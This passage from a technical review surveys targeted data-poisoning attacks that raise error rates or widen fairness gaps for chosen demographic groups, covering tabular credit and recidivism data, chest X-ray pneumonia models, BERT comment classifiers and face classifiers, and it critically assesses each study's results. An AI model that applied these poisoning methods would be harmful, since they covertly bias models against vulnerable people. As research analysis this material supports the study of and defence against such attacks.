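FeatureMatch is the more direct threat to fairness because the attacker can choose which group to target. On UCI Adult, with two poisoned samples for each member of the group, accuracy for Black women high-school graduates fell from 91.4 to 76.7 per cent. On UTKFace, accuracy for white people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 percentage points. The face classifier receives only pixels as input, so it must have learned features related to age and race without labels for either.

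The attacks were much weaker when the attacker did not know the victim's architecture. Jagielski and colleagues made clusters with ResNet-50 and attacked VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Average target damage for the five worst-hit clusters was about 16 per cent, compared with 62 per cent when the architectures matched. They conclude that knowing the architecture helps but is not necessary. However, the damage stayed at about 16 per cent when they raised the poisoning rate from 0.5 to 2, which is hard to explain if the poisons caused all of it.

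### Optimising the poisons

Jagielski and colleagues also tried to improve the flipped-label poisons by changing their pixels. They allowed changes of any size that kept the pixel values within the valid range.

The first method extends influence functions from one target to a group. The second, gradient optimisation, is an approximation that takes less compute. The attacker starts with flipped-label poisons and adjusts them over 50 steps to match their gradient to the one that would push the group towards the wrong label. This is equivalent to replacing the Hessian H in the influence formula with the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. For example, if the loss has curvature 10 along one parameter and 0.1 along another, influence functions divide a gradient of (1, 1) by these values and predict a shift proportional to (0.1, 10), while gradient optimisation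 predicts one proportional to (1, 1).

The table gives average target damage over ten selected UTKFace subpopulations, in per cent.

| Model and method | Rate 0.5 | Rate 1 | Rate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer retrained, label flipping | 3.2 | 8.4 | 12.2 |
| Last layer retrained, gradient optimisation | 4.9 | 15.5 | 20.6 |
| Last layer retrained, influence functions | 23.8 | 38.6 | 35.2 |
| All layers retrained, label flipping | 13.4 | 23.5 | 31.8 |
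| All layers retrained, gradient optimisation | 13.1 | 18.2 | 18.5 |

When the victim retrained only the last layer, influence functions did by far the most damage but took 5.4 hours per attack, whereas gradient optimisation took 40 seconds. When the victim retrained every layer, gradient optimisation produced less effective poisons than plain label flipping. Influence functions would have taken more than a day per attack, so Jagielski and colleagues did not complete that test.

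Gradient optimisation assumes that the poisoned model is one small training step away from the clean one. This is a tolerable approximation when only the last layer changes, but retraining every layer for 12 epochs can take the model far from the point where the attacker computed the gradients. Jagielski and colleagues connect the method's failure to earlier evidence that influence functions become unreliable on deep networks. That may not be the whole explanation, because gradient matching also relies on small steps and still works against deep networks. However, gradient matching differs from gradient optimisation in several ways, including matching only the direction of the gradients and restarting the search several times.

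### Single-image attacks on clustered targets

Clustering can also help an attacker who wants to target particular images. Jagielski and colleagues ran the *Witches' Brew* gradient-matching attack on sets of 30 CIFAR-10 images at once, using 500 poisoned images, or 1 per cent of the training set. In half the attacks, the 30 targets came from one cluster within a class, and in the other half they were chosen at random from one class.

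The attack succeeded on 13.4 per cent of the clustered targets and 7.2 per cent of the random ones, averaged over 24 attacks of each kind. Both rates are far below the 90 per cent that gradient matching achieved on single targets, because the same poisons have to work on 30 images. Targets close together in feature space need similar changes to the model, so one set of poisons can work on more of them.

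A few clusters account for the difference. The best attack on a cluster succeeded on 95 per cent of its targets, compared with 30 per cent for the best attack on random images. The ten best attacks on clusters averaged 26.4 per cent, and the ten best on random images averaged 11.4 per cent. The averages imply that the other 14 attacks of each kind succeeded on about 4 per cent of their targets.

A smaller test with influence functions gave a similar result. Koh and Liang had used one altered training image to attack 30 photographs of the same dog. Jagielski and colleagues repeated the attack with 30 photographs of different dogs, chosen either at random or from one cluster. In the five most successful attacks out of ten, the model misclassified an average of 60 per cent of the clustered targets and 24 per cent of the random ones.

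In both tests, the attacker had all 30 targets while making the poisons, and the success rates were measured only on those targets. Attacking a cluster this way is still a sample-level attack in terms of what the attacker knows, even if it might also affect other members of the cluster.

### What makes a group vulnerable

Label flipping harms some clusters more than others. Rose and colleagues studied which groups are easy to attack, using linear classifiers and a stronger attack than label flipping. The attacker first builds a target model that makes the desired errors, then chooses poisons that pull the victim's model towards it. The attacker can choose the features of each poison as well as its label.

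Rose and colleagues define the difficulty of an attack as the smallest number of poisons that makes the model misclassify half the group, divided by the size of the whole clean training set. This is a poisoning rate with a different denominator from Jagielski and colleagues' α. The choice of target model can greatly change the number of poisons needed. In one example, misclassifying half of the same group took 87 poisons with a good target model and 647 with a poor one, which also made errors that the attacker did not need. Rose and colleagues therefore tried many target models for each group and kept the attack that needed the fewest poisons.

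They began with 1,430 artificial datasets, each with two features and two classes. When the classes overlapped heavily, nearly every group was easy to attack. In one such dataset, the hardest group they show needed poisons equal to 3.5 per cent of the training set. When the classes were well separated, difficulty varied much more. In one of these datasets, the groups they show needed poisons equal to between just over 5 per cent and just under 36 per cent of the training set.

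Rose and colleagues found that this variation in difficulty correlated strongly only with what they call the model loss difference. To compute it, they find the model with the lowest loss on the clean training data among those that misclassify at least half the group, then subtract the clean model's loss from that model's loss. The group's size, the clean model's accuracy on the group, and the clean model's loss on the group were also plausible explanations, but none correlated strongly with difficulty.

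A small difference means that a model can get the group wrong while staying almost as good on everything else. If a straight boundary has a cloud of correctly classified points on one side, a slight tilt can move a group at the end of the cloud to the other side. A group in the middle may be just as close to the boundary, but the boundary cannot move past it without also misclassifying some of its neighbours, whose correct labels counteract the attack. In one dataset, Rose and colleagues show two groups of similar size, both classified perfectly and about equally far from the boundary, but one took half as many poisons to attack as the other.

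The model loss difference also correlated strongly with attack difficulty on UCI Adult, where Rose and colleagues attacked 2,736 groups that the clean model did not already misclassify. These groups contained only people earning $50,000 or less, and the attacker wanted the model to predict that they earned more. Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, attacks were easier when more people with the same attributes earned over $50,000. These people are already in the training data with the label that the attacker wants for the group.

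Groups with similar shares of high earners still varied widely in difficulty. Rose and colleagues compare two groups of women in clerical jobs who differ only in how the census describes their relationship status. The "not in family" group had a difficulty of 0.07 and the "unmarried" group had a difficulty of 0.02, which correspond to about 1,100 and 310 poisons for 15,682 training examples. The two descriptions alone give little reason to expect this difference.

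The model loss difference is useful, but it takes work to compute and doesn't give a simple rule for who is at risk. It is also closely related to the attack, because the attacker uses the same kind of target model to choose the poisons. Rose and colleagues tested only linear classifiers, and a stronger attack might change the ranking of the groups.

### Whether larger models are more susceptible

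A network with more parameters can curve its decision boundary around a group that a linear classifier could not separate from its neighbours. Jagielski and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since attacks did more damage when the victim retrained every layer. But their small and large models also differed in other ways, such as the amount of pre-training.

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test, with 1,626 poisoning experiments on models of different sizes. They used the datasets UCI Adult, CivilComments (online comments) and CelebA (celebrity photographs). They compared four versions of the language model BERT on the comments, and three versions of the image network ResNet, with 11 million to 45 million parameters, on the photographs.

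The attacker flips the labels of existing training examples instead of adding new ones. At α = 2, the attacker flips two-thirds of the group's labels, which leaves two wrong labels for every correct one. This takes fewer poisons than reaching the same ratio by adding two for every member, but the attacker must be able to change the victim's own data.

Target damage was generally greater on larger models. At α = 1, the relative increase from the smallest model to the largest was 82 per cent for UCI Adult, 27 per cent for CivilComments and zero for CelebA. At α = 2, the increases were 89, 45 and 22 per cent respectively.

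Larger models are often more accurate before an attack, so they can lose more accuracy. To account for this, Gupta and colleagues also compared accuracy after the attack. On CivilComments at α = 2, DistilBERT was less accurate than the much smaller BERT Tiny on 21 of 32 groups. On CelebA, the largest model was less accurate than the smallest on 6 of 8 groups. Higher starting accuracy cannot explain why the larger models ended up less accurate on these groups.

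Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. In one attack, Gupta and colleagues targeted 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists, out of 269,037 training comments. At α = 2, the attack labelled about 209 of them toxic. Target damage was 2 per cent on BERT Tiny and 82 per cent on BERT Medium. Damage to the largest groups was high and almost independent of model size. Damage to the smallest groups was low for every model, averaging 4 per cent on CivilComments and 9 per cent on CelebA.

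Larger groups seemed easier to attack in the study by Gupta and colleagues, whereas Rose and colleagues found that size made little difference. The two results may be compatible because the studies measure attacks differently. Gupta and colleagues flip a fixed share of each group's labels, so a group ten times as large receives ten times as many poisoned samples. Rose and colleagues count the poisoned samples needed and compare that number with the size of the whole training set. If the number needed does not depend on the group's size, flipping a fixed share will produce too few poisoned samples in the smallest groups and more than enough in the largest.

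Linear models can lose more accuracy than other models when the flipped labels are not confined to one group. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipping the labels of 20 per cent of a set of handwritten digits, without targeting any group, reduced the accuracy of logistic regression, a linear model, by 7 percentage points, but that of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, by at most 0.75 points. A linear model has one boundary for all inputs. Gupta and colleagues show in a two-dimensional example that correctly labelled neighbours can keep this boundary in place when the wrong labels are confined to one group. Errors spread through the whole dataset leave fewer correctly labelled neighbours to keep it there.

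### Missed pneumonia in chosen patient groups

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) attacked models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays, to make them miss the disease in patients of a chosen age or sex. They trained a standard image network, DenseNet121, on about 18,500 X-rays from a public collection. For each target group, they changed between 5 and 100 per cent of the positive labels to "no finding" and left the images unchanged.

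Kulkarni and colleagues altered the validation data in the same way, so a developer validating the model would be checking it against the attacker's labels. They kept the correct labels in the test data. They mainly measured the false negative rate, the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model classifies as not having it.

Each attack has a vulnerability score, which measures how quickly the group's false negative rate rises, relative to the rate for all patients, as the attacker flips more labels. By this score, patients aged up to 20 were the most vulnerable age group, at 3.85, and patients aged 40 to 60 the least, at 0.94. Two other networks gave the same order for these groups. Women scored higher than men with DenseNet121 (3.91 and 3.59) but lower with both other networks.

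The damage often spread to similar patients. Flipping labels for patients aged 60 to 80 gave that group a score of 2.54 and those aged 40 to 60 a score of 1.74. When the attack targeted female patients aged up to 20, they scored −0.18, while male patients of the same age scored 1.99. The target group had only about 430 training images and 137 test images, and Kulkarni and colleagues warn that the score can be wrong for small groups. Still, the result suggests that the model was better at recognising young patients than at recognising young female patients.

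The score may also exaggerate how selective the attacks are. It compares a group with the average, so a group can get a negative score even when the attack harms it, yet Kulkarni and colleagues interpret a negative score as a sign that the group is unaffected. Suppose an attack raises the false negative rate from 20 to 60 per cent for women and from 20 to 30 per cent for men. If equal numbers of women and men have pneumonia, the overall rate rises to 45 per cent. Men would get a negative score because their rate is 15 points below average, although the model misses pneumonia in 50 per cent more men than before.

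This attack can leave the AUROC unchanged. The AUROC is a common measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, and it does not depend on the score at which a patient is declared sick. Suppose the attacker flips three-quarters of the positive labels for women, and the model learns to give women with pneumonia a score of 0.25 and healthy women a score of 0. The model still ranks the women perfectly, but with a threshold of 0.5 it misses every woman with pneumonia. In the actual experiment, flipping 75 per cent of women's positive labels significantly raised their false negative rate but did not significantly change their AUROC. The same was true for patients aged up to 20.

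Kulkarni and colleagues call the attacks undetectable because overall performance did not change significantly. They trained five models for each setting, so their tests could easily miss a modest change. The attacks also needed many flipped labels. For patients aged up to 20, the false negative rate was still below average when the attacker flipped half of the positive labels, and it rose above average when between 50 and 75 per cent were flipped.

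The best evidence of a group-level effect comes from two other collections of X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC. The attack on patients aged 60 to 80 scored 2.54 on held-out images from the poisoned collection, 2.45 on CheXpert and 2.41 on MIMIC, so the damage extended to patients from other sources. Kulkarni and colleagues could not test this for children because neither CheXpert nor MIMIC includes paediatric patients.

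### Two tests from 2026

A whole class can also be the target group if it is rare. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tests a vehicle classifier in which trucks make up about 3 per cent of the training examples. Relabelling 48 trucks (0.5 per cent of the training set) as cars made the model classify 95.7 per cent of test trucks as cars. Overall accuracy remained 87.6 per cent. Flipping four times as many labels gave the same success rate but lowered overall accuracy to 86.4 per cent.

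The paper points out that destroying accuracy on a class that makes up a share β of the data can reduce overall accuracy by at most β, but this holds only if other classes are unaffected. Here the limit is 3 points, and getting nearly all trucks wrong should have lowered accuracy by almost that much if the clean model recognised them well. Measured accuracy did not fall at all, so either the clean model already got many trucks wrong or gains on other classes happened to cancel the loss.

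Attacks that flip existing labels require access to the victim's data. *(A)iSpy* (2026) considers an attacker who has compromised the infrastructure on which the victim trains. The attacker chooses a group, such as green cars, and trains a small detector to recognise its members. This task is simpler than the victim model's because it involves only one group. The attack then makes the victim's model associate the group's features, such as green paint, with a wrong class, such as birds.

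## Attacks on fairness in tabular data

An attack on fairness aims to widen the difference between two groups, and raising one group's error rate is only one way to do this. In the earlier lending example, the model accepts 50 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. An attacker could make it accept another 10 per cent of A and reject another 10 per cent of B. This would double the demographic parity gap but leave the overall acceptance rate at 40 per cent, so a lender who monitors only the overall rate would not notice the change.

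*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi et al., 2020) suggests two motives for attacking fairness. One attacker might want to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair, and may not care which group gains. Another might profit from biased decisions about credit or loans, and so cares which group they favor.

Most of this research uses tables in which each row is a person and sex or race is a column. Zeng and colleagues point out that an attacker can change a person's recorded group by editing one entry. The classifiers in the main experiments below also receive that column as an input, so it can work like the "member" feature in the earlier toy classifier. A change to its weight affects everyone in the group, including people who apply years later.

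### The influence attack on fairness

Mehrabi and colleagues propose two attacks. The first adapts influence functions, which estimate how a change to the training data would affect a chosen loss. The attacker wants to favour an "advantaged" group, such as men applying for certain jobs, over a "disadvantaged" one:

1. The attacker picks one person with a positive label from the advantaged group and one with a negative label from the disadvantaged group.
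2. They add copies of these two people to the training data until the copies number ε times the clean examples.
3. They train a model on everything and estimate how altering the features of the two people would change the attack loss. They then move both in the direction that raises it.
4. If an anomaly detector would reject the altered examples, they move them to the nearest point it would accept. Then they return to step 3.

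The attack loss is ℓ_acc + λℓ_fairness. The first term is an ordinary classification loss, which the attacker wants to be high. The second is

ℓ_fairness = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ)

Here zᵢ is 1 if person i belongs to the advantaged group and 0 otherwise, z̄ is the average of these values, and d(xᵢ) is the person's signed distance from the decision boundary, positive on the "yes" side. The sum estimates the covariance between group membership and distance. If a share q of people are advantaged, this covariance equals q(1 − q) times the difference between the two groups' average distances. Raising it pushes the advantaged group towards "yes" and the disadvantaged group towards "no".

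Distance from the decision boundary is only a proxy for the model's decisions. In an example with four applicants, two from each group, the model accepts those at positive distances. The advantaged applicants are at 3 and −1, and the disadvantaged applicants are at 1 and −3. The groups' average distances are 1 and −1, so the covariance between group membership and distance is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The model accepts one applicant from each group, so the demographic parity gap is zero. If the attacker moves the applicant at −1 to 1, the covariance rises to 0.75 and the gap to 0.5. Moving the applicant at 3 to 5 instead also raises the covariance to 0.75, but it changes no decisions, so the gap stays at zero.

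Mehrabi and colleagues knew of only one earlier poisoning attack on fairness, from *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020). The attack maximises the total loss on disadvantaged people plus λ times the total loss on advantaged people, where λ is the number of disadvantaged people divided by the number of advantaged people. In the form that Mehrabi and colleagues print, this objective gives the two groups' average losses equal weight and has no term that increases with the difference between them.

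### The anchoring attack

The second attack needs no gradients. The attacker chooses an advantaged person with a negative label and a disadvantaged person with a positive label as "anchors", then places poisoned points near each anchor that belong to the same group but have the opposite label. Training on these points shifts the decision boundary so that the model classifies more advantaged people as positive and more disadvantaged people as negative.

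The attacker can pick the anchors at random or choose "popular" ones. A popular anchor has many neighbours with the same group and label, so moving the decision boundary across it should change the predictions for more people.

Mehrabi and colleagues let the attacker place poisons anywhere within a distance τ of an anchor, but set τ to zero in their experiments. Unless the anomaly detector forces a change, each poison is an exact copy of the anchor with its label reversed. The attack amounts to label flipping with many copies of two people's records, whereas Jagielski and colleagues used many different members of the group.

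The placement of the poisons resembles a sample-level attack, because the attacker picks two particular points as anchors and clusters poisons around them. However, the anchors come from the clean training data, and the attacker does not need the model to misclassify the two people they represent. The attacker uses them to move the decision boundary for everyone else.

### Results and replications

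Mehrabi and colleagues tested both attacks on three datasets, with sex as the group attribute. In German Credit, the model predicts whether a borrower's credit is good or bad. In COMPAS, it predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will commit another crime within two years. In Drug Consumption, it predicts whether a person has ever used cocaine. They measured fairness by the demographic parity gap and the difference in true positive rates.

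The influence attack on fairness widened the gaps most. It also beat the loss of Solans and colleagues, but Mehrabi and colleagues ran that loss in their own search procedure, so they compared the losses, not the complete attacks. The anchoring attack beat that loss in most cases. An older influence attack, designed only to reduce accuracy, did so very well but had little effect on fairness. Raising λ in the fairness version widened the gaps, and a low λ made it behave like the older attack.

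Mehrabi and colleagues recommend the anchoring attack for harming fairness with little effect on accuracy. Later results suggest that an attacker has to choose between doing the most harm to fairness and preserving accuracy. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong ran the random version of the anchoring attack against logistic regression on COMPAS, adding as many poisons as there were clean examples. They generated 100 candidate sets of poisons. When they kept the set that left accuracy highest, accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points and the demographic parity gap grew by 0.155. When they kept the set that harmed fairness most, the gap grew by 0.608, but accuracy fell by 13.4 points.

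Attempts to replicate the original results had mixed success. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues, in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, could not reproduce them from the paper alone and found it difficult even with the original code. After rewriting parts of the code and making many assumptions, they found support for three of the five main claims. They also showed that how well the attacks work depends on the rule for stopping the search. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, in a report with the same title, had more success, confirming that both attacks harm fairness more than earlier ones did and that λ controls the loss of accuracy. A third replication, by Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022), has a title beginning "[¬Re]", which its journal, *ReScience C*, uses to mark failed replications. The general finding that such attacks can widen the gaps seems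 fairly safe, since two teams obtained it with their own code, but the exact size of the original effects is much less certain.

Nalmpantis and colleagues also reversed the influence attack so that a developer could use it to make a model fairer. Reversing the sign of λ makes the added examples reduce the bias already in a dataset, and some value of λ should bring the measured bias to zero.

### Whether these attacks need the test data

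Zeng and colleagues state that Mehrabi and colleagues use test data to craft their poisons. This is correct for the influence attack on fairness, because the attack's loss is defined over the test set and step 3 uses the gradient of that loss on the test examples.

The anchoring attack, by contrast, creates poisons without using the test set. Its inputs are the clean training data, the number of poisons and the distance τ. However, according to Chan and Tong, earlier work, including that of Mehrabi and colleagues, chose between finished sets of poisons by their results on an evaluation dataset. If this was the test set, the anchoring attack also used test data, but only to make that choice.

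So only the influence attack clearly combines a group-level aim with access to the test inputs, and it seems to depend on test data less than feature collision does. Feature collision requires the exact target image, whereas the influence attack uses only averages over the test set. A large enough sample of other people from the same population would have nearly the same averages, so an attacker could probably use one instead with little loss of effectiveness. But if the attacker optimises the poisons against the same people used to evaluate the attack, the results may overstate the harm to people the attacker has never seen. The overstatement is probably modest, since the attacker adjusts only two points.

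### Why models trained to be fair can be easier to bias

The attacks described so far target ordinary classifiers. Developers can also train a model under a fairness constraint, which limits how much its behaviour may differ between groups. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* that such a constraint can give the attacker more influence.

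The constraint is a version of equalized odds. For each true label, the model's error rates on the two groups may differ by at most δ, measured on the training data.

As a hypothetical example of how an attacker can exploit this, suppose the training data contain 1,000 majority-group and 100 minority-group examples whose true label is positive. The model misclassifies 50 of the majority examples and none of the minority ones. If the attacker adds 50 unusual minority examples with positive labels, and the model misclassifies all of them, the minority error rate on the training data rises from 0 to 33 per cent.

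An unconstrained model can ignore 50 odd examples, but a model with δ = 0.01 cannot, because the gap between error rates of 33 and 5 per cent is far too wide. The constrained model can learn to classify the odd examples correctly, which may distort its predictions for ordinary people, or it can make about 273 more mistakes on the majority group, so that the error rates become nearly equal. The second option satisfies the constraint on the training data, but the clean test data contain no odd examples, so the model will misclassify about 32 per cent of the majority and almost none of the minority in the test data.

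The attack needs few examples because the subgroup is small. Adding the same 50 misclassified examples to the majority would have raised its error rate only from 5 to 9.5 per cent.

At each step, Chang and colleagues' algorithm searches a pool of real examples for the one with the highest weighted sum of the current loss on that example and the fairness gap that would result if the attacker added many copies of it. It adds the example to the poisons, updates a stand-in model by one step of gradient descent, and searches again. In the most effective version, the stand-in has no fairness constraint. On COMPAS, most of the poisons this version chose came from the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the rarer label, although the algorithm was not designed to look for small subgroups.

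They considered two attackers. One can only select which real examples enter the training data, without changing their features or labels. This attacker could be someone who influences which cases an organisation collects. The other can also flip labels. The table gives the equalized odds gap on clean test data for logistic regression on COMPAS, with race as the group attribute and poisons equal to 10 per cent of the clean training set. Figures are averages over 100 runs. The chosen examples in the "no constraint" column come from an attack that targets only accuracy.

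| Poisons added | No constraint | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Random examples | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Random examples, labels flipped | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Chosen examples, original labels | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Chosen examples, flips allowed | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The fairness constraints work when there is no attack, but under attack the strictest constraint produces the widest fairness gap, about twice that of the unconstrained model. Letting the attacker flip labels adds almost nothing to the damage, and flipping labels at random does little harm, so the damage comes from which examples the attacker chooses.

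The constrained models also lost accuracy. When the poisons equalled 20 per cent of the clean data, these models were barely more accurate than a classifier that always predicts the more common label. Unconstrained models misclassified nearly all the poisons, which means they had learned little from them. Models with δ = 0.01 classified about 20 per cent of the poisons correctly at the 10 per cent rate and almost 40 per cent at the 20 per cent rate, while their accuracy on the clean training data fell.

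As in the invented example, the attack on the constrained models reduced accuracy much more for the majority group, white defendants, than for the minority, even though the gap between the groups widened. The minority lost more only in the unconstrained model. Chang and colleagues describe the attacked models as more discriminatory than unconstrained ones, which is true only of the size of the gap.

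The way the experiment split the data probably helps the attacker. Models are not very accurate on COMPAS, so Chang and colleagues first removed the examples that a trained model found hardest to classify. They kept these out of the clean training and test sets but put them in the attacker's pool. This made the clean data easier to classify than real data and gave the attacker a supply of difficult examples. Those examples alone do not explain the result, because adding them at random produced a gap of only 0.15 at δ = 0. Chang and colleagues observed the same patterns on the Adult census data, with gender as the group attribute.

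This attack does not need test data because it estimates test loss from the loss on clean training data. The attacker needs the clean training set, the type of model, the training settings and the constraint. An attacker who only selects examples changes no labels or features, so every poisoning example is a genuine record. Zeng and colleagues object that the attacker cannot specify which group to attack. This is because Chang and colleagues aim to reduce overall accuracy, and the fairness gap is a by-product of doing so against a constrained model.

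*Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks* (Jo, Sohn and Lee, 2022) derives bounds on how much of the training data an attacker must corrupt to defeat a classifier trained under a fairness constraint. *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attacks systems that first convert each person's data into a representation meant to contain no demographic information. The poisoned data causes the system to include that information again, so a classifier built on the representation can discriminate.

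### A guarantee for naive Bayes

Chan and Tong studied how much poisoning can increase the unfairness of models without fairness constraints. In the extreme case, a classifier assigns the positive label to everyone in the advantaged group and the negative label to everyone else. Its demographic parity gap and equalized odds gap are then both 1. They define the equalized odds gap as the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates between the groups.

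They prove that an attacker with an unlimited budget can always force a naive Bayes classifier into this state. For each possible answer y, naive Bayes multiplies together how common y is in the training data, how common the person's group s is among examples labelled y, and how common each of the person's other features is among those examples. It then picks the answer with the larger product:

P(y) × P(s | y) × P(x₁ | y) × … × P(x_K | y)

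The attacker adds advantaged examples labelled "yes" and disadvantaged examples labelled "no", with their other features drawn at random. They choose the numbers so that both labels end up equally common. As the poisons multiply, the ratio between the "yes" and "no" products for an advantaged person changes in three ways:

- The ratio of the two P(y) terms is 1, because the labels are equally common.
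- The ratio of each pair of feature terms approaches 1, because the random poisons swamp any link between features and labels.
- The ratio of the two group terms grows without limit. Nearly every "yes" example is now an advantaged person, and almost no "no" example is.

Eventually the group term outweighs everything else, and the same argument in reverse applies to the disadvantaged group.

A small dataset shows how many poisons "eventually" can require. Suppose group 1 has 300 positives and 200 negatives, and group 0 has 200 positives and 300 negatives. For a member of group 1, the group term favours "yes" by (300/500) ÷ (200/500) = 1.5 to 1. The attacker adds k positives to group 1 and k negatives to group 0, so there are now 500 + k examples with each label. The ratio becomes

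(300 + k) / 200

A member of group 1 may have other features that favour "no" by 3 to 1. If those feature terms stay fixed, the classifier predicts "yes" only when (300 + k)/200 exceeds 3, so k must exceed 300. Since the attacker poisons both groups, the attack needs more than 600 poisoned examples for 1,000 clean ones.

Random features reduce the number of poisons needed, because they weaken the evidence for "no". Suppose the 3-to-1 evidence comes from a single yes-or-no feature, which 100 of the 500 positives and 300 of the 500 negatives have. If half the poisons also have it, k must be at least 138, or 276 poisons in total. That is still about 28 per cent of the size of the clean data, and it flips predictions only for people whose other features favour "no" by at most 3 to 1, whereas the theorem requires the classifier to ignore even the strongest evidence.

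With 50 poisoned samples, or 5 per cent of the clean data, k is 25 and the group ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.625. If the feature terms stay fixed, the answer changes only for people whose other features favour "no" by a ratio between 1.5 and 1.625. The theorem proves that the extreme state is reachable, but it doesn't help much in judging what an attacker with a realistic budget could do.

### The Proportional Fairness Attack

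Chan and Tong's practical method, the Proportional Fairness Attack, keeps the rule that a poison's label must match its group but chooses the features more carefully:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the clean data and the poisons added so far.
2. They choose a group for the next batch of poisons.
3. They find real members of that group whose predictions go against the intended pattern, such as advantaged people whom the surrogate rejects.
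4. They copy a batch of these people, label the copies to match their group, add them to the training data and start again.

If the surrogate already treats the whole group as intended, the attacker fills in random features, as in the theorem. The attacker builds 100 candidate datasets this way and keeps the one with the best balance of unfairness and accuracy on an evaluation set. The method needs no gradients, so it also works on models such as decision trees, for which influence functions are unsuitable.

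The rule for step 2 is puzzling because, as printed, it gives the attacker no reason to choose one group over the other. Each group's margin works out to its number of positives minus its number of negatives, divided by the size of the whole dataset. The attacker picks the group whose poisons would most widen the difference between the two margins. But adding positives to group 1 widens it exactly as much as adding the same number of negatives to group 0. In the small dataset above, 100 poisons of either kind raise the difference from 0.20 to 0.27. The rule can distinguish the groups only if the attacker computes the margins from something else, perhaps the surrogate's predictions. Chan and Tong tested other parts of the method separately, but not this one.

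They compared the attack with the anchoring attack on the same three datasets, using four kinds of model. The table shows the COMPAS results when half of the final training set is poisoned. The anchoring figures are for random anchors, with the final set chosen for its effect on fairness.

| Model | Anchoring: accuracy | Anchoring: equalized odds gap | Proportional: accuracy | Proportional: equalized odds gap |
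|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −0.065 | +0.373 | −0.419 | +0.775 |
| Logistic regression | −0.134 | +0.665 | −0.281 | +0.770 |
| Decision tree | −0.017 | −0.036 | −0.306 | +0.775 |
| Nearest neighbours | −0.055 | +0.053 | −0.044 | +0.159 |

The anchoring attack works on the first two models but hardly at all on the others, probably because its poisons are copies of two people. A nearest-neighbour classifier changes its predictions only near those copies, as in the one-dimensional example at the start, and a decision tree can isolate them in a small branch. Logistic regression has a single boundary, so moving it for those copies moves it for everyone. The Proportional Fairness Attack copies many different people, so it can affect more of the group even when each copy has only a local effect. On the drug data, it widened the equalized odds gap of the nearest-neighbour model by 0.749,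 compared with 0.082 for anchoring. In four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, it reached the maximum gap of 1, which anchoring never did.

In these results, half the training data is poisoned, and accuracy falls by 18 percentage points or more in eleven of the twelve combinations. This does not fit Chan and Tong's description of the attack as stealthy, using a small fraction of crafted examples while preserving overall performance. They also tested smaller budgets, and at most of these their attack still harmed fairness more than anchoring did. An attacker can also give accuracy more weight when choosing the final dataset, but this narrows the gap.

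Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable near the extreme state, because a model that decides by group alone is right only about people whose label matches their group. Based on the composition of the three training sets, such a model would have an accuracy of about 62 per cent on German Credit, 59 per cent on the drug data and 51 per cent on COMPAS. Always predicting the more common label would give 70, 55 and 55 per cent. A developer who checked accuracy would be unlikely to deploy the German Credit or COMPAS model, since both do worse than this baseline.

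The direction of the effect is believable, but a 42-point fall in accuracy is hard to reconcile with the COMPAS data. A naive Bayes model that decided by sex alone would be about 51 per cent accurate on this dataset, so a fall of that size would mean that the clean model was about 93 per cent accurate. Chang and colleagues report that models on COMPAS do little better than always predicting the more common outcome.

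The attacker in these tests has the victim's training data. Chan and Tong leave to future work attacks in which the surrogate differs from the victim's model and attacks on models trained to be fair. It is also unclear whether the attack is test-data-free. The poisons come from training examples, but the attacker chooses the final dataset by its results on what Chan and Tong call a separate hold-out test set, and they describe splitting each dataset only into training and test parts. If the hold-out set is the test part, the attacker picked the best of 100 candidates using the same data on which the attack was then evaluated.

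## A clean-label attack on a demographic group in face images

In a photograph, information about sex or race is spread over thousands of pixels, whereas a table has an entry for it that an attacker can edit. A crude change to the pixels leaves a picture that a labeller would reject. Zeng and colleagues tried to bias face classifiers against one group without making such crude changes, flipping labels or using test data. Their motivating example is a system that predicts from a face whether someone will commit another crime. The classifiers they attacked predict whether a person is attractive, whether they are smiling, and how old they are.

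### Giving smiling men the features of women

Zeng and colleagues call the attack "cross-attribute" because the attacker manipulates one attribute, such as gender, to damage predictions of another, such as smiling. To attack smiling men, the attacker slightly changes the pixels in photographs of them so that the classifier's feature extractor gives them features like those of smiling women. The images still look like smiling men to a person, and both labels are still correct. The attacker adds these poisoned images to the training data, and the victim retrains the final layer with the extractor frozen. Zeng and colleagues also add an equal number of clean images from the other demographic groups so that the dataset still looks balanced.

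To see how this can bias a model, suppose the training set has 1,000 photographs each of smiling men, unsmiling men, smiling women and unsmiling women. The attacker adds 200 poisoned photographs of smiling men and 200 clean ones of smiling women, so anyone checking the photographs will count 1,200 smiling people of each sex. But if the poisons have women's features, the final layer trains on 1,400 smiling faces with women's features and 1,000 with men's, along with 1,000 unsmiling faces of each kind. Among the faces with women's features, 58 per cent now smile, compared with 50 per cent of those with men's. Training can reduce the loss by treating women's features as evidence of a smile, so a man has to smile more clearly than a woman to be classified as smiling. Zeng and colleagues describe this as pulling the decision boundary towards the attacked group.

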